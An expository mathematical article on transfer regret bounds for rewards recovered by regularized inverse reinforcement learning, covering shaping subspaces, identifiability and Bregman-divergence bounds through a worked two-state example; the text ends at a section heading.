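# Transfer regret bounds for rewards recovered by regularized inverse reinforcement learning

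## Background: recovering a reward from a regularized expert

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from an expert's behavior. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down the reward, a number for each situation and action, and an algorithm searches for the behavior that collects the most reward over time. IRL is useful because, for many tasks such as driving, people can demonstrate good behavior far more easily than they can write down what makes it good.

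The usual reason to recover the reward instead of copying the expert is that a reward should remain valid when the environment changes. A copied policy is useful only where the expert acted, whereas a recovered reward could be used to train, for example, a different car in a different city. Economists have a similar motive. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) cite Robert Lucas's 1976 critique that people's decision rules change when their conditions change, so forecasting their behavior under new conditions requires knowing their preferences and not only their past decisions. But an expert's behavior does not determine the reward uniquely, and two rewards that explain it equally well in one environment may lead to quite different behavior in another. If one learns a reward in one environment and optimizes it in another, how much does one lose,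 measured by the expert's true reward?

### The regularized decision problem

The standard model is a Markov decision process with a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions and a distribution ν₀ over starting states. At each step, an agent in state s picks an action a, receives the reward r(s,a) and moves to state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a), where P is called the transition law or the dynamics. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 gives reward t steps ahead the weight γ^t. A policy π specifies the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state.

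Without any further ingredient the inverse problem is nearly hopeless. An optimal agent can always do with a single action per state, so its choices reveal which action is best and nothing about by how much, and a constant reward makes every policy optimal. The literature on transfer bounds therefore models the expert as maximizing reward minus a convex penalty h on the policy, the regularizer:

(1 − γ) E_π [ Σ_t γ^t ( r(s_t, a_t) − h(π(·|s_t)) ) ]

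The factor 1 − γ puts the total on the scale of a single step's reward. The penalty makes the expert spread probability over several actions, more evenly when their values are similar. A common interpretation is that the penalty models bounded rationality.

This objective is awkward as a function of the policy, but it becomes a concave maximization after a change of variable. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair:

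μ(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)

Its entries sum to one, and wherever the state frequency ν(s) = Σ_a μ(s,a) is positive, the policy follows from it as π(a|s) = μ(s,a)/ν(s). Expected discounted reward is now just the inner product ⟨r, μ⟩. Not every probability distribution over state-action pairs is an occupancy measure, since the frequency of a state must equal what flows into it. To write this compactly, let E be the operator that copies a function of the state to all actions, (Ev)(s,a) = v(s), and let P also stand for the operator that averages over next states, (Pv)(s,a) = Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′). The Bellman flow constraints are then

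(E − γP)ᵀ μ = (1 − γ) ν₀,  μ ≥ 0,

and the vectors that satisfy them form the set M_P of occupancy measures under P. The agent's problem is to maximize J(r, μ) = ⟨r, μ⟩ − h̄(μ) over M_P, where h̄(μ) is the average penalty of the policy belonging to μ. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that h̄ inherits strict convexity from h for any regularizer, which earlier authors had shown only for special cases such as entropy. The optimum is therefore unique. Write RL_P(r) for it.

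Two regularizers carry most of the theory. Both have a weight τ > 0, the temperature, and both lead to an explicit optimal policy in terms of q(s,a), the optimal regularized value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. For the Shannon entropy,

h(p) = τ Σ_a p(a) log p(a),  π(a|s) = exp(q(s,a)/τ) / Σ_a′ exp(q(s,a′)/τ).

For the Tsallis entropy with parameter 1/2,

h(p) = −2τ (Σ_a √p(a) − 1),  π(a|s) = (τ / (x_s − q(s,a)))²,

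where x_s is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The difference lies in the tails. Take a state with two actions whose values differ by 10τ. The Shannon expert picks the worse action about once in 22,000 visits and the Tsallis expert about once in 120, so that poor actions remain much easier to observe in the Tsallis case.

The bounds require h to be strongly convex and steep. Strong convexity with constant c means that h lies above each of its tangent planes by at least (c/2)‖p′ − p‖², which limits how far the optimal policy can move when the reward changes a little. The constant is τ in the 1-norm (the sum of absolute differences) for the Shannon regularizer and τ/2 in the Euclidean norm for the Tsallis-1/2 regularizer. Steepness matters for recovering the reward from the policy. A regularizer is steep if its gradient becomes unbounded as an action's probability goes to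 zero. Both regularizers are steep, because their derivatives in p(a), τ(log p(a) + 1) for Shannon and −τ/√p(a) for Tsallis-1/2, diverge at zero. The optimal policy then gives every action positive probability, because the penalty falls infinitely fast as an action's probability first rises from zero.

An example from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour shows why steepness matters. It has one state and two actions, with rewards 0 and 2. Under Shannon entropy with τ = 1, the expert plays them with probabilities 0.12 and 0.88, and the log-odds recover the reward difference of 2. Under the penalty ‖μ‖₂²/2, which is strongly convex but not steep, the expert plays the better action with probability one. It would do the same for any reward difference of at least 1, so even an observer who knows the policy exactly cannot tell how much worse the other action is beyond that minimum.

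### The inverse problem and transfer regret

The expert has an unknown reward r^E and acts optimally for it in a source environment with dynamics P⁰, so that its occupancy measure is μ^E = RL_P⁰(r^E). To say how far a given μ is from optimal for a reward r under dynamics P, define

SubOpt_P(r, μ) = max over μ′ in M_P of J(r, μ′), minus J(r, μ).

With perfect knowledge of the expert, the inverse problem asks for a reward r̂ with SubOpt_P⁰(r̂, μ^E) = 0. A user then takes r̂ to a target environment with dynamics P and computes its optimal policy there. The transfer regret is the loss of that policy by the expert's own standard,

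SubOpt_P(r^E, RL_P(r̂)).

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) defines r̂ as ε-transferable to a set of dynamics if the transfer regret is at most ε for every P in the set, and as exactly transferable if the regret is zero for every such P. The transfer regret reverses the order of SubOpt's two arguments from the inverse problem. An IRL algorithm controls how well the expert performs under the recovered reward in the source environment, but the user cares how well the policy optimized for the recovered reward performs under the expert's reward in the target environment.

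Their paper also contains an example small enough to compute by hand. It has two states and two actions, each labeled 0 and 1, with a uniform initial state distribution, γ = 0.9, and Shannon entropy as the regularizer with τ = 1. The expert reward r^E is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the source P⁰, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. Because the actions have no effect, the expert chooses each with probability 0.5. An expert with reward −r^E would do the same, so an IRL algorithm might return r̂ = −r^E.

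In the target, action 0 keeps the agent in state 0 and every other move leads to state 1. (The paper's main text prints this transition law with the roles of the states changed, but its reported figures fit the version here.) The optimal policy for r^E leaves state 0 with probability 0.79 at each step, while the optimal policy for r̂ leaves it with probability 0.04. Under r^E, their regularized values, including the entropy bonus, are 1.62 and 1.14, so the transfer regret is 0.48. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report 4.81, which is the same quantity without the factor 1 − γ.

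### Potential shaping and the quotient distance

The mix-up between r^E and −r^E is an instance of a general ambiguity that Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999 under the name of potential shaping. Pick any function v of the state and add to the reward the term

(E − γP)v, that is, v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′).

The agent in effect receives v of the current state and pays back the discounted v of the next one. Along a trajectory the payments cancel in pairs and only v(s₀) survives, which was fixed before the agent made any choice. The flow constraints give the same result in one line, since for every occupancy measure μ under P

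⟨(E − γP)v, μ⟩ = ⟨v, (E − γP)ᵀμ⟩ = (1 − γ)⟨v, ν₀⟩.

The right-hand side does not depend on μ, so shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount and preserves all comparisons between them. We therefore cannot tell from behavior under P, optimal or not, whether a shaping term has been added to the reward.

These terms form a linear subspace of the space of rewards, the shaping subspace U_P = im(E − γP). It has as many dimensions as there are states, and it always contains the constant rewards (take v constant). Apart from the constants, its contents depend on P. The difficulty of transfer comes from this dependence, because a term that changes nothing in the source may well change the ranking of policies in the target. In the example, P⁰ sends every state-action pair to the same distribution over next states, so γP⁰v is constant and U_P⁰ consists of all rewards that depend on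 the state alone. The expert reward is one of these, so under P⁰ it is equivalent to the zero reward.

Since differences inside U_P do not matter under P, a sensible distance between rewards should ignore them. For a subspace V, the quotient distance between r and r′ is

min over u in V of ‖r − r′ + u‖₂,

or in other words the length of the part of r − r′ perpendicular to V. In the example, list the state-action pairs in the order (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1). Then r̂ − r^E = (0, 0, −2, −2), with ordinary length 2.83. Modulo U_P⁰ the distance is zero. Modulo the constants it is 2, because adding 1 everywhere gives (1, 1, −1, −1) and no other shift gives anything shorter. For the target, setting v to 1 in state 0 and 0 in state 1 shows that U_P is the span of the constants and (0.1, 1, 0, 0). The component of that vector perpendicular to the constants is (−0.175, 0.725, −0.275, −0.275), and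 projecting onto it removes 1.71 from the squared length of 4. What remains is 2.29, the square of 1.51. The two rewards coincide as far as the source is concerned and lie 1.51 apart in the target, where their optimal policies do in fact diverge.

The bounds for regularized IRL assume that a single reward function r(s,a), which depends only on state and action, holds in every environment. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) allow the reward to depend on the next state as well. The shaping term v(s) − γv(s′) is then harmless under all dynamics, but there is a worse ambiguity. Behavior depends only on the average of r(s,a,s′) over next states, so one can move reward from one possible next state to another without affecting behavior, as long as the average under the old dynamics stays the same.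 They prove that, for every state-action pair where the new dynamics differ from the old, this can give the new average any value, which rules out any guarantee of transfer. Assuming a single r(s,a) avoids the problem, but it is a real restriction. For instance, a bonus for arriving in a state satisfies the assumption only if one credits it a step later, as a reward for being there.

### What an exactly known policy identifies

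Suppose now that an observer knows the expert's policy in the source without error, as well as P⁰, γ and τ. For Shannon entropy the softmax formula rearranges to τ log π(a|s) = q(s,a) − V(s), where V is the optimal regularized value of a state. Substituting q = r + γP⁰V gives

r = τ log π + (E − γP⁰)V.

The policy determines the first term. The second is a shaping term that depends on V, which the policy does not constrain. Cao and colleagues proved that for every function v of the state, there is exactly one reward under which the observed policy is optimal and v is its value function. The rewards that fit the expert are therefore exactly r^E + U_P⁰. Cao and colleagues also note that a reward has |S||A| entries, while a policy has only |S|(|A| − 1) independent ones, and that the |S| missing numbers are the values of v. In the two-state example, the policy fixes two of the four numbers.

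*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces this result to Magnac and Thesmar, who established the non-identification in 2002 for dynamic discrete choice, the econometric counterpart of entropy-regularized IRL. Skalse and colleagues obtained the same characterization for experts that maximize causal entropy, with the reshuffling over next states as an additional freedom in their setting. They also note that trajectories give no information about unreachable parts of the environment. The transfer literature excludes this problem by assuming that every policy visits every state with frequency at least ν_min. A starting distribution that covers all states is enough to guarantee this, and in the example it ensures a frequency of at least 0.05. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the identification result to general, possibly continuous, state and action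 spaces, up to changes of the reward on events that have probability zero under the expert.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) used convex analysis to show that regularizers other than Shannon entropy can also identify the reward. A reward makes μ^E optimal exactly when it equals the gradient of h̄ at μ^E plus a vector normal to the feasible set there. In the interior of M_P, the normal vectors are exactly the shaping terms. On the boundary, where some action has probability zero, the reward of that action can also be lowered by any amount without making μ^E suboptimal. Steepness keeps the optimum off the boundary, so every steep regularizer, including Tsallis-1/2, identifies the reward up to U_P⁰. The sparse variant of Tsallis entropy, which some IRL methods use, is not steep and has no such guarantee. A binding safety constraint can also prevent identification, even under Shannon entropy.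 In the one-state case above, if the better action is capped at probability 3/4 and the expert plays it with that probability, any reward difference of log 3 ≈ 1.10 or more fits the behavior.

One remedy is to watch experts with the same reward in two environments, P⁰ and P¹. Each leaves its own shaping subspace undetermined, so the rewards that fit both are r^E + (U_P⁰ ∩ U_P¹). The intersection always contains the constants, which affect no decision anywhere, and the best possible outcome is that it contains nothing more. Cao and colleagues stated this as a condition on pairs of value functions, which they did not verify in their experiments. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a check on one matrix. Two experts identify the reward up to a constant if and only if

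rank [E − γP⁰, E − γP¹] = 2|S| − 1.

The rank of the combined matrix is the dimension of U_P⁰ + U_P¹, which equals 2|S| minus the dimension of U_P⁰ ∩ U_P¹. The rank is therefore 2|S| − 1 exactly when the intersection is one-dimensional. Their theorem also covers experts with different discount factors.

We can illustrate the condition by adding a second source to the example. Under P¹, the next state is 0 with probability 0.25, except that action 0 in state 0 raises this to 0.25 + β. The shaping subspace of P¹ is spanned by the constants and (1 − 0.9β, 1, 0, 0), and that of P⁰ by the constants and (1, 1, 0, 0). The subspaces coincide and the rank is 2 when β = 0, but the rank is 3, as required, for any β > 0. The second expert then slightly avoids action 0 in state 0, which rules out −r^E.

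In some environments, no number of experts is enough to identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues consider states that include an exogenous variable, such as the weather or a stock price, which evolves depending only on its own past. Let f be any reward that depends only on this variable. Because nothing else affects the variable, v − γPv = f has a solution v that also depends only on it. So f belongs to the shaping subspace of every such environment, even if the variable evolves differently in each. This ambiguity does not affect which actions are best unless actions influence the variable in the target environment.

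For a steep regularizer, r̂ and r^E have the same optimal policy under P exactly when their difference d lies in the shaping subspace U_P. Every shaping subspace contains the constants, so a reward known up to a constant transfers exactly to all dynamics. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved the converse, that a reward which transfers exactly to all dynamics in a neighborhood of the source, however small, must be known up to a constant. Their 2023 theorem also requires transfer across all levels of the safety constraints. Their 2024 paper states the result without constraints, for any full-dimensional set of dynamics, meaning one that contains all small perturbations of some member.

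A short argument makes the converse plausible in the unconstrained case. Let d = v − γPv, and suppose we perturb the transition probabilities of a single pair (s,a). Policies that avoid a in s are unaffected, so they still have value function v for the reward d. If d is still a shaping term, its potential must therefore still be v. The equation for (s,a) then implies that the perturbation did not change the average of v over next states. Since this must hold for every small perturbation, v is constant, and so is d. For a single given target, a much weaker condition is enough, which is that the undetermined part U_P⁰ ∩ U_P¹ lies inside U_P.

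The other remedy is to assume more about the reward. If it depends only on the state, a single expert can be enough. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, the requirement is that the shaping term v(s) − γE[v(s′)|s,a] depend on a for every non-constant v, so the actions must have sufficiently varied consequences. When transitions are deterministic, Cao and colleagues reduce this requirement to the connectedness of a graph in which two states are linked whenever some third state has actions leading to each of them. They also recount a 2017 result by Amin, Jiang and Singh that a learner who observes a demonstrator in suitably chosen environments can recover a state-only reward up to a shift and a scale. The scale stays undetermined because that demonstrator has no entropy term to fix it.

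Assuming that the reward depends only on the state is not enough by itself to recover it. In the example, r^E satisfies this assumption, but the expert under P⁰ still gives no information about r^E because the actions have no effect there. Under P¹ with β > 0, a single expert would be enough. An alternative is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that if the span of these features meets the shaping subspace only at zero, then one expert with a steep regularizer and no safety constraints determines the reward completely, including its additive constant.

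All of these results assume that the expert's policy is known, but in practice it must be estimated from finitely many demonstrations. Skalse and colleagues describe their results as limits for infinite data, and Cao and colleagues remark that with estimated policies, recovery depends on whether the linear system behind the two-expert result is well conditioned. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes work that describes the set of compatible rewards from work that estimates a policy and then reconstructs a reward from it. In the example with β = 0.1, the expert under P¹ picks action 0 in state 0 with probability 0.476, and an expert with the opposite reward would pick it with probability 0.524. A modest error in the estimated policy is therefore enough to confuse the two, even though the rank condition holds. Realistically, a learner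 can obtain a reward r̂ with SubOpt_P⁰(r̂, μ^E) ≤ ε̂ for some small positive estimation error ε̂, and the rewards that satisfy this form a larger set than r^E + U_P⁰.

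## How an error in the reward becomes regret

An IRL algorithm can make the expert's behavior nearly optimal under r̂ in the source. The regret in a target then depends on how far r̂ is from r^E and on how much regret a reward error of that size can cause. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour base their transfer theorems on one inequality that addresses both. For two rewards under the same transition law P, it bounds the regret from above and below in terms of the square of their quotient distance modulo U_P.

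Let r be the reward an agent optimizes and r′ the reward used to judge the result. Write μ = RL_P(r) and μ′ = RL_P(r′). The regret is then SubOpt_P(r′, μ). For the transfer regret, r is r̂, r′ is r^E and P is the target. For the estimation error, r is r^E, r′ is r̂ and P is the source.

### Regret as a divergence between behaviors

The Bregman divergence of the regularizer is

D(μ, μ′) = h̄(μ) − h̄(μ′) − ⟨∇h̄(μ′), μ − μ′⟩.

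The Bregman divergence measures the vertical gap at μ between h̄ and its tangent plane at μ′. When h̄ is strictly convex, the gap is positive unless μ = μ′. If h̄ were ‖μ‖₂²/2, the divergence would be half the squared distance between μ and μ′, but in general it is not symmetric.

For a steep regularizer, and for every occupancy measure μ under P,

SubOpt_P(r′, μ) = D(μ, RL_P(r′)).

The proof combines two facts already established. For a steep regularizer r′ − ∇h̄(μ′) is a shaping term (with Shannon entropy, ∇h̄(μ′) is τ log π′, where π′ is the policy of μ′), and a shaping term has the same inner product with every occupancy measure, so it is orthogonal to μ′ − μ. One can therefore replace r′ by ∇h̄(μ′) in the definition of the regret without changing its value:

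SubOpt_P(r′, μ) = ⟨r′, μ′ − μ⟩ − h̄(μ′) + h̄(μ) = ⟨∇h̄(μ′), μ′ − μ⟩ − h̄(μ′) + h̄(μ),

and the last expression is D(μ, μ′). Mei and colleagues had proved the identity for entropy in 2020, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extended it to all steep regularizers.

In terms of policies the divergence is an average over states. O'Donoghue (2022), in *On the connection between Bregman divergence and value in regularized Markov decision processes*, gave a short independent proof of the identity in this form. If D_h is the Bregman divergence of the penalty h on action probabilities, and π and ν are the policy and state frequencies of μ, then

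SubOpt_P(r′, μ) = Σ_s ν(s) D_h(π(·|s), π′(·|s)).

For Shannon entropy, D_h is τ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence Σ_a π(a|s) log(π(a|s)/π′(a|s)). The weights ν(s) are those of the policy being evaluated, not the optimal policy, so a mistake in a state adds little to the regret if the policy that makes it seldom visits that state.

In the target environment of the two-state example, both actions in state 1 have the same consequences, and the policies for r^E and −r^E both choose between them evenly, so all the regret comes from state 0. The agent that optimizes −r^E stays there with probability 0.96 at each step, compared with 0.21 for an agent that optimizes r^E, which gives a KL divergence of 1.32. It spends a fraction 0.364 of its discounted time in state 0. Multiplying this fraction by the divergence gives 0.48, the transfer regret found earlier by comparing values. If the agent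 optimizes r^E and the observer judges it by −r^E, the fraction is 0.062, the divergence is 2.00, and the regret is only 0.12.

The derivation uses occupancy measures because the KL divergence is averaged over states. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) points out that the state-weighted KL divergence is not a Bregman divergence as a function of two policies, since it need not be convex in its first argument. It is a Bregman divergence as a function of two state-action distributions. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) had already proved the corresponding result for average-reward problems and deduced that the conditional-entropy penalty is convex.

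Without steepness, the identity weakens to an inequality. O'Donoghue shows that if the optimal policy gives some action probability zero, the divergence can be smaller than the regret. In the one-state example with the penalty ‖μ‖₂²/2 and rewards 0 and 2, the optimal agent always plays the better action. An agent that always plays the worse one has regret 2, while the divergence between the two behaviors is 1. If the better reward rises from 2 to 100, the regret grows to 100, but the divergence remains 1 because neither behavior has changed.

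### The same regret as a divergence between rewards

To bring in the distance between rewards, consider the optimal regularized value as a function of the reward:

h̄*(r) = max over μ in M_P of ⟨r, μ⟩ − h̄(μ).

The optimal value, as a function of r, is the convex conjugate of h̄ restricted to M_P. It is convex because it is a maximum of affine functions of r. Its gradient at r is the optimal occupancy measure RL_P(r), so a small increase in the reward of one state-action pair raises the optimal value in proportion to how often the optimal policy visits that pair.

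Since μ is optimal for r, h̄*(r) = ⟨r, μ⟩ − h̄(μ). Substituting this into the definition of the regret gives

SubOpt_P(r′, μ) = h̄*(r′) − h̄*(r) − ⟨r′ − r, μ⟩.

This is again a Bregman divergence, generated by h̄* and taken between rewards. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) derives the same expression for the optimality gap of an agent whose behavior is optimal for a modified reward. In the target of the example, the optimal values for r^E and −r^E are 1.62 and −0.13, and the inner product is 1.27, so the regret is 1.62 + 0.13 − 1.27 = 0.48, as before.

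Regret is thus the amount by which the optimal value curves away from its tangent plane between r and r′. Since shaping terms shift the value of every policy equally, h̄* has no curvature along U_P, and only the quotient distance d between r and r′ matters. Bounding the curvature of h̄* in the remaining directions gives the two-sided bound of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour:

(σ/2) d² ≤ SubOpt_P(r′, RL_P(r)) ≤ d²/(2η).

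The primal constant η is the strong convexity constant of h̄ over the occupancy measures, in the Euclidean norm. The dual constant σ is the strong convexity constant of h̄* over the class of rewards containing r and r′. η appears in a denominator because a sharply curved function has a gently curved conjugate, and vice versa.

### Why each side holds

Both halves follow from one decomposition. For any occupancy measure m under P,

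J(r′, m) − J(r′, μ) = ⟨r′ − r, m − μ⟩ + [J(r, m) − J(r, μ)].

The left side is what the agent would gain, by the observer's standard, if it switched its behavior from μ to m. The regret is the largest such gain. The first term on the right is the gain due to the difference between the rewards. The bracket is never positive because μ is the best behavior for r.

For the upper bound, let x = ‖m − μ‖₂. The first term is at most dx because m − μ is orthogonal to U_P, so only the part of r′ − r perpendicular to U_P contributes. Strong convexity makes the bracket at most −(η/2)x². The gain from changing behavior is therefore at most dx − (η/2)x² for every m. This expression reaches its maximum, d²/(2η), at x = d/η. The bound is quadratic in d because a small reward error moves the optimal behavior by a distance of order d, and each unit of movement adds at most d to the gain.

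To prove the lower bound, it is enough to find one m with a large gain. Let m = μ + αw, where w is the part of r′ − r perpendicular to U_P and α is a small positive step. Moving along w preserves the flow constraints, and the first term of the decomposition is αd². By the identity above, the bracket equals −D(m, μ), where D(m, μ) is the loss under r from leaving its optimum. If ∇h̄ is Lipschitz with constant L in the relevant region, meaning that it changes by at most L times the distance moved, then D(m, μ) is at most (L/2)α²d². The regret is therefore at least (α − Lα²/2)d², and one can take σ = 2α − Lα². The best step, α = 1/L, would give σ = 1/L.

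Two obstacles to that choice make σ depend on the reward class. First, the point m must not have negative entries, so α times the largest distance between two rewards in the class has to stay below the margin that separates the optimal occupancy measures from the boundary of M_P. Second, L depends on that margin. A steep regularizer cannot have a Lipschitz gradient on all of M_P, because its gradient diverges near the boundary, while a Lipschitz gradient stays bounded on a bounded set. For Shannon entropy, the second derivatives of h̄ grow like τ/(ν(s)π(a|s)) as the probability π(a|s) of an action shrinks. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore assume a compact reward class, whose optimal policies keep all action probabilities above some positive level, and require ∇h̄ to be Lipschitz only on closed convex sets inside the relative interior of M_P. Their proof adapts a theorem of Goebel and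 Rockafellar on the local form of this duality to distances modulo U_P.

An example with one state and two actions shows that no single σ works for all rewards. Suppose the penalty is Shannon entropy with τ = 1. The rewards (0, x) and (0, x + 1) have a quotient distance of 0.71 for every x. At x = 0, an agent that optimizes the first reward has a regret of 0.12 under the second. At x = 10, the regret is only 0.000017, because an agent optimizing either reward almost always chooses the better action. Observing such an expert shows that one action is much better than the other, but gives very little information about whether the difference is 10 or 11.

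The lower bound in effect contains two steps, from regret to behavior and from behavior to reward. For Shannon entropy, the first step needs no reward class. Pinsker's inequality bounds differences in probability by the KL divergence. It implies that if the expert has regret ε̂ under r̂, then the 1-norm difference between its action probabilities and those of the optimal policy for r̂, averaged over the states the expert visits, is at most √(2ε̂/τ). Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour had already obtained a bound of this form in 2023. The second step is more delicate because the reward is τ log π up to shaping. Two policies that pick some action with probabilities 0.001 and 0.0001 are almost the same, but the corresponding entries of τ log π differ by 2.3τ.

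### How the two sides work together

In the source, an IRL algorithm delivers SubOpt_P⁰(r̂, μ^E) ≤ ε̂. The lower bound converts this into closeness of the rewards:

d_P⁰ ≤ √(2ε̂/σ),

where d_P denotes the quotient distance between r̂ and r^E modulo U_P. In the target, the upper bound converts closeness into low regret:

SubOpt_P(r^E, RL_P(r̂)) ≤ d_P²/(2η).

The two suboptimalities have their arguments in opposite order, but this is not a problem because the distance between r̂ and r^E is the same in both directions. The asymmetry of the divergence, which changed 0.48 to 0.12 in the example, affects where the regret falls between the two bounds.

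If target and source were the same, the two steps would combine to bound the regret by ε̂/(ησ). The upper bound is quadratic in d, so its square cancels the square root and the guarantee is proportional to the estimation error. If the upper bound were linear in d, the guarantee would instead be proportional to √ε̂, and making the estimation error a hundred times smaller would improve it only tenfold. The factor 1/(ησ) weakens the guarantee when η and σ are small, and the two effects multiply.

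When the target and source differ, the first step controls d_P⁰, but the second needs control of d_P. In the example, −r^E is at distance zero from r^E modulo U_P⁰. In the second source with β = 0.1, the expert's regret under −r^E is 0.0013 and the distance is 0.13. An algorithm with an error tolerance of 0.002 would accept the reversed reward in both sources. Modulo the target's shaping subspace, however, the distance is 1.51. The two-sided bound doesn't rule this out, because it applies to one transition law at a time. It does give a limit that holds for all targets, since every shaping subspace contains the constants and d_P therefore can't exceed the distance modulo constants, which is 2 here.

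### What the assumptions are needed for

Steepness matters only for the lower bound. The derivation of the upper bound used the optimality of μ for r and the strong convexity of h̄, and neither requires every action to have positive probability. The quadratic upper bound therefore also holds for a penalty such as ‖μ‖₂²/2, which is not steep, although Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour state both bounds for steep regularizers. The lower bound fails for this penalty, whatever positive value σ takes. In the one-state example, the rewards (0, 2) and (0, 100) lead to the same behavior and to zero regret in either direction, though their quotient distance is 69.

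The other assumption, exploration, is that every policy visits each state with frequency at least ν_min. If a state were unreachable, changing its rewards would cause no regret, so again no positive σ would exist. States that are reachable but rarely visited weaken the bound more gradually, because the second derivatives above have ν(s) in the denominator, so L grows as ν(s) falls.

For the upper bound, exploration is a convenience. Strong convexity of h bounds how much the penalty reacts to changes of the policy, and one has to translate this into changes of the occupancy measure. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour do so by way of the state in which the two policies differ most, which brings in a factor ν_min because that state may be a rare one. But the flow constraints also imply

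(1 − γ) ‖μ − μ′‖₁ ≤ Σ_s ν(s) ‖π(·|s) − π′(·|s)‖₁,

with the same weights ν(s) as in the policy form of the divergence. Averaging over states instead of taking the worst one then gives strong convexity without ν_min.

### Quadratic and linear dependence on the error

Some upper bound survives even if the penalty is not strongly convex, or if there is none. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove for an arbitrary regularizer that

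SubOpt_P(r′, RL_P(r)) ≤ 2d.

If the optimum for r is not unique, this holds for every optimal μ. Adding a shaping term to r changes no optimal policy, so we can add the one that brings r closest to r′ in the maximum norm. Let δ be the largest difference that remains in any entry. Because an occupancy measure sums to one, replacing one reward with the other changes the value of any fixed policy by at most δ, and the optimal value also changes by at most δ. The regret is therefore at most 2δ, and δ is no larger than d.

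Without a regularizer, the linear dependence is unavoidable. Suppose the true rewards of two actions in a single state are 0.1 and 0, and the recovered rewards are 0 and slightly above 0. The agent always picks the wrong action and loses 0.1, about 1.4 times the quotient distance. With Shannon entropy and τ = 1, the agent would pick each action about half the time, while the optimal policy picks the better one 52.5% of the time, and the loss would be 0.00125. If the reward difference shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, the loss falls to 0.01 without the regularizer and to 0.0000125 with it. The regularized loss is so small because a small reward error changes the policy only slightly, and a slight change near a smooth maximum lowers the objective very little.

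The target of the two-state example behaves in the same way. Shrink the error by a factor t, so that the recovered reward is r^E + t(−r^E − r^E), with t = 1 for the fully reversed reward:

| t | Distance d | Regret | Regret divided by d² | Linear bound 2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.51 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.151 | 0.00031 | 0.013 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.0151 | 0.0000026 | 0.011 | 0.030 |

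Between the last two rows, the error falls tenfold and the regret falls somewhat more than a hundredfold. The drop from the first row to the second is even steeper because the fully reversed reward changes the policy in state 0 and also keeps the agent there much longer. By the two-sided bound, the values in the fourth column must lie between σ/2 and 1/(2η). Therefore η cannot exceed 2.4 in this target, and σ cannot exceed 0.023 for any reward class that contains these rewards.

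The quadratic bound is smaller than the linear bound, 2d, only when d is below 4η. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove the bound with η = 0.0005 for this example, so d must be below 0.002. With that constant, the linear bound is smaller in all three rows of the table, even though the true regret is already close to quadratic in the last two. For small errors, the curvature of h̄* near r^E would give a far closer estimate of the regret than either worst-case bound.

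The second source also shows the difference between the two rates. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour used the linear bound to show that the expert's regret under −r^E there is at most of order β, where β is the small effect of the action on the next state. Since the distance between the two rewards modulo U_P¹ is also of order β, the quadratic bound improves this to β². The exact regret is 0.0013 at β = 0.1 and 0.000011 at β = 0.01. A nearly uninformative source is therefore worse for the learner than the linear bound suggests. Each time the action's effect becomes ten times weaker, the learner needs an estimation error about a hundred times smaller to rule out the reversed reward from the data.

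The linear bound helps little with transfer when the expert is unregularized, because the expert's behavior no longer limits the reward distance in the bound. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect guarantees like theirs to be hard to obtain in that setting without a smaller reward class, such as rewards that depend only on the state, or specific assumptions about the set of rewards that fit the expert. With a steep regularizer, the expert's behavior does limit the distance modulo U_P⁰. The remaining step is to bound the distance modulo U_P in terms of that distance, which depends on the relative position of the two subspaces.

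## Principal angles between transition laws

The rank condition for two experts determines whether two shaping subspaces share anything beyond the constants, but does not measure how close together they lie. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour built the two-state example to show that closeness matters. Its two sources satisfy the condition for every β > 0, yet an IRL algorithm with a fixed error tolerance will accept the reversed reward r̂ = −r^E once β is small enough. The loss in the target is the same for every β, since neither the target nor the two rewards depend on β.

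### The target environment recomputed

The size of that loss depends on the target's transition law, which the paper seems to misprint. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give it as P(0|s,a) = 1{s = 1, a = 0}, so the agent reaches state 0 only by taking action 0 in state 1. Recalculating with that law does not reproduce their quotient distance of 1.51 and regret of 4.81.

Under the printed law, both actions in state 0 lead to state 1, so only the choice in state 1 affects where the agent goes next. The optimal policy for r^E leaves state 1 with probability 0.34, and the optimal policy for r̂ leaves it with probability 0.64. The KL divergence between the two policies in state 1 is 0.19, and the agent that optimizes r̂ spends a fraction 0.60 of its discounted time there. The regret is the product of these two numbers, 0.114, or 1.14 as an unnormalized discounted sum. The quotient distance is 0.80.

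The version of the target used in the earlier calculations, P(0|s,a) = 1{s = 0, a = 0}, gives 1.51 and 4.81 (or 0.481 under the paper's normalized definition). The printed condition therefore very probably has the wrong state. This recalculation is the only evidence for the correction, since the paper has the same formula in its main text and its appendix. Transfer fails under either law, but the loss is about four times larger under the corrected one.

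### Definition and computation
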